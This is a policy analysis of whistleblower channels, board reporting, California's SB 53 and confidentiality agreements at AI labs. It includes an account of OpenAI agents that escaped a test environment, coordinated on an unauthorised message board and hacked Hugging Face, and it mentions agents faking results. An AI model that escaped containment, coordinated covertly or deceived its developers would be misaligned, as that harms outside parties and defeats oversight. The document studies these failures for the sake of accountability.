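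At the typical reporting rate, a company with 3,000 staff would receive only about a dozen reports a quarter, and a board committee could read a list of that length in a few minutes. This weakens the case for letting handlers decide which reports to escalate, which is that directors have limited time and may overlook the important complaint if they receive every one. Discretion also leaves no trace when a handler decides against escalation, unless the company records the decision and its reasons, which OpenAI does not promise to do.

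Reports of other kinds of harm are less certain to reach the board. Anthropic's quarterly updates cover only the RSP, so its published rules do not guarantee that directors would hear about harassment by an executive or harm to an individual user, though its unpublished policies may.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information". A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is *large* if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Some of the law's other duties apply to every frontier developer.

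The process must accept good-faith disclosures about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The table compares the duties with what AIWI found in OpenAI's policy in January 2026.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who must comply | OpenAI's policy, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Notify covered employees of their rights | All frontier developers | No commitment to an annual notice |
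| Provide an anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers | Present |
| Give the reporter "a monthly update" on the investigation and the company's response | Large frontier developers | Only an update within 30 days and, for some cases, a check after closure |
| Share disclosures and responses with officers and directors "at least once each quarter" | Large frontier developers | No commitment |
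| Exempt accused officers and directors from that sharing | Large frontier developers | No separate route for complaints about senior leaders |

AIWI's criticism is strongest on the monthly and quarterly duties, which are explicit in the statute. On two points it asks for more than the law does. SB 53 lets a company choose between a permanent workplace notice and a yearly written one that staff acknowledge, while AIWI treats the notice as both annual and always on display. AIWI also asks for a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, but the statute only lifts the duty to share a disclosure with the person accused. AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy appears to open the anonymous channel to all staff, which is more than the law requires.

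The statute mentions an "investigation of the disclosure" but does not separately require one. A covered employee at OpenAI who raises a safety concern might therefore receive monthly updates on a review that would never produce a finding.

It is also unclear which companies these duties bind. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI the only other publicly known frontier developer. The list depends on public knowledge of how much computing power companies use, so the law may cover others too. xAI has probably become a large frontier developer since January, because SpaceX now owns it and affiliates' revenue counts toward that status. Anthropic writes that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, which suggests that it expects the law to apply to it.

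### Full reports or summaries

LawAI values the quarterly duty because it gives the board an overview of employees' concerns and a check on the reporting channel itself. The strength of that check depends on what the directors receive. The statute requires companies to share "the disclosures and responses", and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the duty in the same terms. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, instead tells companies to share "summaries" of disclosures and responses.

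The difference could be large. Suppose the directors received this entry about the skipped test:

> One report closed this quarter. Substantiated. Corrective action complete. No material safety risk.

Every word of it could be true, but a director would not learn from it that the model had been public for seven weeks before anyone tested its ability to help with cyberattacks, that the officer who investigated had also approved the release, or that the researcher received a poor performance review in September. Adding these facts would take three more sentences.

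Sending the full text also has a risk, because its details can identify an anonymous reporter. SB 53 requires companies to share disclosures with officers as well as directors, and some of those officers may work closely with the launch manager she reported. The exemption for accused people would not help her, because it applies only to officers and directors, and he is neither. A sensible compromise would be to remove details that identify the reporter but keep every fact about the model and the company's response. The statute does not mention editing, so a company that did this would be relying on its own interpretation.

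If SB 53 covers Anthropic, its board may be entitled to more detail about some reports than about others. Under the RSP, the board receives "updates", and a summary would satisfy that requirement. SB 53 arguably requires that directors receive the disclosure itself. Anthropic's lawyers would have to decide which rule applied to each report, or apply the stricter one to all of them.

### Reports about the chief executive

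If OpenAI's investigator had to agree on an outcome for the chief executive, someone would have to bring in the board, because a chief executive has no other manager. The policy does not say who would do this. The compliance team could ask the Audit Committee to take over, but they would be making that request about their own chief executive. A report sent straight to a director would avoid this problem.

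At Anthropic, at least one recipient of a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must be a board member. The company has no matching rule for reports about its chief executive. Staff can raise a concern with either the RSO or at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, but that executive may well report to the chief executive. The chief executive and the RSO decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model, so a report about a release could concern both of them.

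The director who receives the report may not be independent either. In the version of the reporting policy that AIWI described in December 2025, that director was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A director with no executive job would be a better recipient for a complaint about either of them.

SB 53 requires companies to share disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter, but if a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". On a plain reading, the company may leave the accused person out but is not forbidden to tell them. The exemption also applies only when there is an allegation against that person. If a researcher reports a missing test and names nobody, the disclosure goes to every officer, including one who approved the launch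 knowing the test was missing.

A board that hears about a chief executive's conduct may still find it hard to act. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details publicly. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A dated file of reports and findings would have given the directors something to show employees and investors, though it would not have guaranteed a different result.

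### Boards that depend on management

The November 2023 dispute was about whether the chief executive had kept the board properly informed. Directors in any company face a milder version of this problem because they meet a few times a year and executives prepare most of what they read. Anthropic's RSP does not specify who writes the board's quarterly update. If the RSO writes it, the directors learn about possible failures from the person responsible for preventing them.

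Anthropic has some checks on this. It regularly reviews its own implementation of the RSP, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could easily confirm that the company sent four updates, but their accuracy is harder to confirm, and the RSP limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might not compare the entry about the skipped test with the case file.

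Directors could make that comparison themselves. A committee could pick two or three closed cases each quarter, read the complete files, and speak to the head of compliance without other executives present. Neither company's published policy provides for this or prevents it.

### What companies have disclosed about use

No AI developer regularly publishes how many reports it receives. The closest thing to a disclosure came through METR, an outside evaluator that Anthropic asked in 2025 to review its assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might autonomously commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether any employees had blown the whistle about that assessment or the documents behind it, such as the published account of Opus 4's testing. Anthropic answered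 METR's follow-up questions partly in writing and partly on calls, and METR describes the responses in an appendix. AIWI counts the exchange as informal disclosure of how staff had used the reporting system.

METR's question is a good one for any evaluator to ask, because reviewers otherwise rely mostly on evidence the company selects. But it concerned a single assessment, and METR had to raise it. An answer of "none" would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff had no concerns or that they didn't trust the channel.

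Anthropic's Risk Reports could provide regular figures on the number and outcome of noncompliance reports, but the RSP does not include these in its list of required contents. A Risk Report must describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards departed from its earlier description of them. It might therefore describe a breach that an employee reported without mentioning the employee's report.

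The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a Risk Report in which Anthropic disclosed failures of its own but redacted one incident. A Claude model that read the redacted account judged the incident important and concluded that Anthropic could publish it in some form. The Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review.

Anthropic already has to update its board on these reports every quarter, so publishing a yearly total would take little extra work. OpenAI could also publish a yearly total.

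### California's yearly summaries

The first public figures may come from California. From 1 January 2027, the state's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies must file, lists the Governor and the Legislature as recipients and gives no end date. The first report will presumably cover everything the office has reviewed since the law took effect.

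It will not measure how staff use the companies' own channels. It covers only reports that the Attorney General reviewed, so a concern raised only internally or only with a federal agency will not appear. It is also limited to reports from covered employees, so if the researcher who noticed the missing test works on an unrelated product, her report to the state might not count.

The numbers will probably be small, which makes them hard to interpret. Ten reports could describe ten separate dangers or one skipped test that ten colleagues noticed. Zero reports could mean that the companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to report. The figures would be much more informative if they included how many people first reported internally and how long they waited for an answer, but the California Legislature did not require either. The Attorney General must also leave out anything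 that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality. Because so few companies are covered, that could rule out a breakdown by company.

If a company hid a critical safety incident and an employee reported it to the Attorney General, the case could appear in the Attorney General's summary but not in the one by the Office of Emergency Services. Readers could not match cases across the two summaries, because both will be anonymised. They could not request the underlying documents either, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports and companies' incident reports from California's public records law. Either office can share individual reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

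## Incidents known inside the company and not acted on

Staff who notice a dangerous model or user often handle it as part of their ordinary job, by answering an alert, writing an incident record or sending a recommendation to a manager. A whistleblowing policy does not oblige anyone to reply to these. Two cases at OpenAI show how a warning can stop at this stage. In July 2026 the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, weeks after staff had first seen signs of trouble. In the other case, staff reviewed a user's ChatGPT account, but OpenAI did not call the police, and eight months after the review the user killed eight people in British Columbia. Both cases have led to lawsuits, so much of the evidence consists of untested allegations and the company's own account.

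### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table is based on the technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
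|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the hacking test, where agents were using such a board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service was compromised at administrator level | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
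| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from about 10 to 13 July, and the alert that exposed them came six days after the attack ended.

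The entry for 27 June matters most because it shows that responders already knew agents were leaving messages for one another. According to OpenAI, on 5 July the message board's existence and the messages' significance still "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detection and response. The people handling the July incident therefore apparently lacked crucial information that others in the company had. Testing resumed two days later, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

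The advice not to stop the test may have seemed reasonable that day, because on-call engineers see many false alarms and agents in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking. But security responders mainly look for intruders. Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend, are the ones to judge whether agents should be cooperating without permission, and OpenAI does not mention anyone asking them. The company acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident.

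Even less is public about the sighting in late May. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whether the team wrote an incident record or told anyone else. Its two documents differ slightly on fault. OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have". It is still reviewing how staff handled the weeks before the attack.

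### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It attributes this to a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

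OpenAI says that some staff saw the signs, but that the people with authority over the response did not learn of them or did not understand them. This does not exactly fit either ignoring the signs, which means knowing of the danger and carrying on, or missing them because of poor monitoring. OpenAI's account could still help the state, which also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. To show that OpenAI ignored the signs, the state would need the messages and incident records from May and June.

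Bonta's most quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total could include trivial episodes as well as serious ones, but it shows that OpenAI counted them, at least in retrospect.

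The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, credited its own security team with finding the activity. The technical report partly reconciles the two accounts. An alert on 19 July showed OpenAI that agents were attacking its systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. On this account, OpenAI detected the misbehaviour itself but needed Hugging Face to identify the victim, and it still failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

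The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He added that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs do have the same problem, but that does not answer the allegation about warnings inside OpenAI.

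California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes as one violation, each defendant would owe at most about $200,000, but the court might instead count every customer OpenAI misled. No court has ruled on the claims.

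### What the outside review covered

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the incident, and three of their researchers published their findings on the same day as the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days through an unauthorised shared message board. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They wrote that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

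The review examines how the agents behaved and reasoned from 26 June to 13 July, a period that begins a month after the first sighting and ends before OpenAI's response on 19 July. It is good independent evidence that the attack happened roughly as OpenAI described, but it does not establish who at OpenAI knew what, or why the test continued after 27 June. The only public sources on those questions are OpenAI's account and California's allegations.

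The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited its scope to the week of the attack, though the reviewers give somewhat wider dates. The reviewers used AI models to help read the agents' records, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that this analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. A reviewer with more time could have read more of the records directly and interviewed the responders.

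### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Each rule addresses a gap exposed by the June and July events. For the most severe automated alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. The change will interrupt some legitimate research, and the rule applies only if the system rates the alert as severe.

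OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It calculated that the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It had already been monitoring many training runs this way, but not these tests.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Staff can report noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern, so the stricter the new version is, the more conduct they could report.

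In September a second episode raised questions about how OpenAI discloses incidents. Reuters reported, in a story republished as NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, that officials had known for weeks about the agents' posts on the German-language wiki. Four people familiar with the matter said that some investigators had wanted to look more widely but that others, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denies that its legal advisers did so. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI did not disclose the episode partly because it did not consider it a security incident.

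OpenAI's three-track disclosure process, published on 16 September, covers incidents of this kind. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The weak point is the track for complex cases. It has no fixed timetable, even though it includes cases that may require OpenAI to notify an outside party, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A wiki owner or software company could therefore wait longest to hear about the incidents that affect it most.

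David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He described the company's safety culture as reactive, and also as "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. There is evidence for both views. OpenAI did pause some training after the attack, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But the escalation rules, the wider monitoring and the disclosure framework all came after an incident had become public.

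Investigators have tried to obtain the internal warnings directly. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In one of the 16 requests in its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports. The answer could reveal whether people warned the company before May, but it could also give a state government the names of staff who spoke in confidence, which may discourage others from raising concerns. Alabama could learn nearly as much by asking for the concerns, their dates and OpenAI's responses without the names.

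### The British Columbia shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. It deactivated the account without telling the police, and she opened another.

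The disputed points are how serious staff thought the danger was, who made the decision and why.

| Question | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was it? | Reviewers saw a credible and specific threat and recommended telling the police | Staff did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral |
| Who decided? | The province says Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled the reviewers; earlier lawsuits name Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Lehane was not involved in the original decision, and the investigators do not report to him |
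| Why not call the police? | To protect the company's reputation | The case did not meet the threshold, and the company also had to consider the user's privacy |

The lawsuits give conflicting accounts of who was responsible, and no independent finding settles it. The denial concerning Lehane came from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) does not quote him naming anyone else. The province bases its claim that leaders overruled staff on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. OpenAI's written record of the review, if it kept one, should show who made the recommendation, who rejected it and why.

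Both descriptions of the threat could be accurate. Reviewers may have thought it credible and specific while nobody could show that it was imminent, and the attack came eight months later. In that case the company followed its threshold, but the threshold was flawed, because police may have the most time to investigate threats with no date attached.

A company that reported every alarming conversation would send police to a large number of harmless users, because many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity. That is a good reason for a high reporting threshold, but it is weaker here because, on the plaintiffs' account, trained reviewers had already read the conversations and picked this one out. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU also allowed it to share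 data with authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to call the police.

A reviewer who disagreed in June 2025 had poor options inside the company. Under OpenAI's 2024 reporting policy, an objection would probably have gone back to the people who made the decision. Deactivating the account also made the matter look resolved in the company's records, although it did nothing about the person. If the company had regularly checked on users whom reviewers had wanted to refer, it might have found the second account.

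Altman later apologised in a public letter for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026). According to the province's complaint, OpenAI added a "red line" against violence to the guidelines for how its models should behave in December 2025, two months before the shooting. That rule covers what ChatGPT says to users but not when staff should call the police.

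British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Its eight counts include negligence and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The province wants damages, including the cost of a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also wants the chat logs, which OpenAI gave to the Canadian police after the shooting but has refused to show provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The logs are the best evidence of whether the reviewers were right to be alarmed. OpenAI may argue that a case about events in Canada does not belong in a California court.

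### Which incidents companies must report to government

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law requires reports only for frontier models, though it encourages them for smaller ones.

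Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so if OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times and no one was injured, the loss of control alone would not require a report to the state. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, covers near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably would not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the test measured hacking ability, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

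The 15-day limit also depends on when a company "discovers" an incident. If the attack was reportable and discovery means the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the report was due by 4 August. If the agents' behaviour was already reportable on 27 June, and an on-call responder's knowledge counts as the company's, the report was due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Using the later date could give a developer more time to report if its staff do not pass information upwards. Outsiders cannot use a records request to check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt.

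The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the first report after a company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
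- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The Hugging Face attack appears to fit the second category, which would have made a report due by 25 July. However, it happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company could argue that the test was exempt. A regulator could answer that the exemption should end when a test reaches somebody else's servers. OpenAI's argument is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model involved, if it was already on the market.

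| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' behaviour seen in late May and on 27 June | Probably not | Probably not |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Only as deception that materially raised catastrophic risk | Probably, unless the exemption for testing applies |
| Agents' posts on the German wiki | Probably not | Unclear, because it was neither plainly a breach nor serious harm |
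| The account flagged in June 2025 | No, even if the law had been in force | No, because nobody had yet come to harm |

As the last row shows, the 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and the list of such incidents does not include a user planning a shooting. Neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told reporters after the Hugging Face attack that reporting such incidents was "still voluntary". That is true of most near misses, but California's law requires some incidents to be reported. Subramanyam supports a federal bill on the subject. OpenAI says it is working on its own proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

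METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A log would have given the leaders who handled the July incident one place to look for the May and June sightings. However, companies have a reason to resist, because California is now using OpenAI's own count against it. If logging remains voluntary, companies that log carefully will produce more evidence against themselves than companies that keep no count.

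## Confidentiality agreements and reports made outside the company

If the researcher gets no useful answer about the skipped cyberattack test, she may want to tell somebody outside the company. Her contract probably limits what she can say. A *confidentiality agreement*, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids her to reveal information the company keeps secret, such as how its tests work. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids her from criticizing the company, even using only public information, so she could break one by writing that a published safety report is careless.

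Companies have a much stronger case for protecting secrets than for banning criticism, and most changes since 2024 have concerned bans on criticism.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, that former staff who criticised the company would lose all their vested equity. This is the stake in the company that they had already earned, and it could be worth millions of dollars.

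Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents that Vox then published showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. The signatures make it hard to blame the terms on junior staff, but they do not prove that Altman lied, because he may have signed without reading the papers closely.

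The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees would risk losing much of their wealth by defying it. They also could not ask former colleagues what they had signed, since the agreement itself was secret.

OpenAI dropped the condition and emailed some former staff to release them from their promises. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from around that time, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to a trick internet companies use when the law forbids them to reveal secret government warrants. A company states that it has never received one, then deletes the statement if one arrives. Former staff can do something similar by saying publicly that they are free to criticise OpenAI. Silence from the others is weak evidence that they are still bound, since many people don't want to post about a former employer.

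On 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more" anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC, the US financial regulator, asking the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage staff from approaching regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers said the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, Whistleblower Network News reported. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, then wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected disclosures. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may never learn what it did with the complaint unless it brings a case.

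### The Right to Warn letter and what has changed

According to AIWI, the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* grew out of conversations that followed Daniel Kokotajlo's public refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement. Harvard Law School professor Lawrence Lessig represented some of the signatories. The podcast episode *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) discusses how far a right to warn should extend.

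The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

| Commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no withholding of vested pay because of it | OpenAI dropped its equity condition, Anthropic has made a written promise, and Google has changed its terms for new hires only |
| An anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous lines, but neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's RSP includes a route to an independent body |
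| A culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets | Hard to measure, and in dispute at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers |
| No retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed | OpenAI's policy protects this only in the European Union, under narrow conditions, and Anthropic's promise covers criticism but not secrets |

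Companies have changed their positions least on letting employees release confidential information publicly. This is also the hardest commitment for them to accept, because each employee would decide when the other processes had failed.

Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its RSP now promises not to impose such obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. If the company does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person can still raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists. These exceptions address the two worst features of OpenAI's old agreement, which required silence about risks and about the requirement itself.

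The promise does not cover every subject. A former employee who wanted to criticise how the company treats its staff could still be bound by a clause, unless that treatment was also a safety concern. Anthropic can also revise the RSP, but any change needs the board's approval and must appear in a public log, so people would at least notice if the company withdrew the promise.

In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over the company's military work and that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that it contained no exception for legally protected disclosures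 and that he had raised it in a formal disclosure in September without result.

Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the post-employment part from new contracts but not from existing ones. In NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, staff ask Google to remove the clause completely from existing contracts too. Their request is reasonable because an amended contract would bind the company, whereas an internal assurance could change when the executive who gave it is replaced. British law already voids contract terms that would block a protected disclosure, but many criticisms of an employer, including Liguori's objection to military contracts, may not qualify as one.

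After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting the book, Transformer reported. A British member of parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach of the resulting order. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. The US National Labor Relations Board has separately ruled that some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses were illegal because they were too broad.

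### US limits on these contracts

Two federal rules matter most to someone who wants to take a concern to the government.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the threat silenced anybody. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that witnesses signed in internal investigations, although it knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting to it. Altman's point that OpenAI never took back any equity would therefore be a weak defence if the agreements did discourage staff from going to the SEC.

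The rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over agreements in which departing staff gave up their right to a whistleblower award. But the rule applies only to possible violations of securities law. Skipping a safety test is not such a violation by itself, though it could become one if the company told investors that it tested every model.

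The second rule is an immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret if they do so:

- in confidence
- to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law

The Act also protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Someone who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can share the trade secret with their lawyer and use it in the case if any document containing it is filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. An employer that leaves it out cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret lawsuit.

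Suppose the researcher sends the California Attorney General a description of how the missing test works. She is probably immune if she suspects that skipping it broke SB 53. If she thinks the omission was lawful but dangerous, the immunity does not apply, because she does not suspect a violation. The Right to Warn signatories described this gap. The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law but not every claim for breach of contract, and it does not permit her to break into systems she has no right to use.

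An employee who reports to a regulator can reduce her risk by leaving out details the regulator doesn't need. For example, the fact that a test never ran is much less likely to be a trade secret than the test's design.

### Whom she can tell

OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally but tells them that they are always free to report to an outside authority, which it defines to include regulators, law enforcement and legislators. They do not have to notify the company first, and it promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. The table shows how the policy and the two federal rules apply to the skipped test.

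| Audience | OpenAI's policy | Federal rules on contracts and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Free to report | Rule 21F-17 applies if she suspects a securities violation |
| California Attorney General | Free to report, with a link to the state's hotline | Trade-secret immunity applies if she suspects a violation of law |
| Member of Congress | Free to report | Immunity probably applies on the same condition |
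| Her own lawyer | Not mentioned | Immunity applies on the same condition |
| Outside evaluator | Not an outside authority | No immunity |
| Journalist | "Media leaks" are misconduct | No immunity |

Taking documents out of the company is riskier than talking about what they contain. OpenAI treats removing its documents from its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law", and the researcher would need legal advice to know whether that exception covered her copy of a launch record. She can instead describe the record to a regulator and let the regulator ask the company for it.

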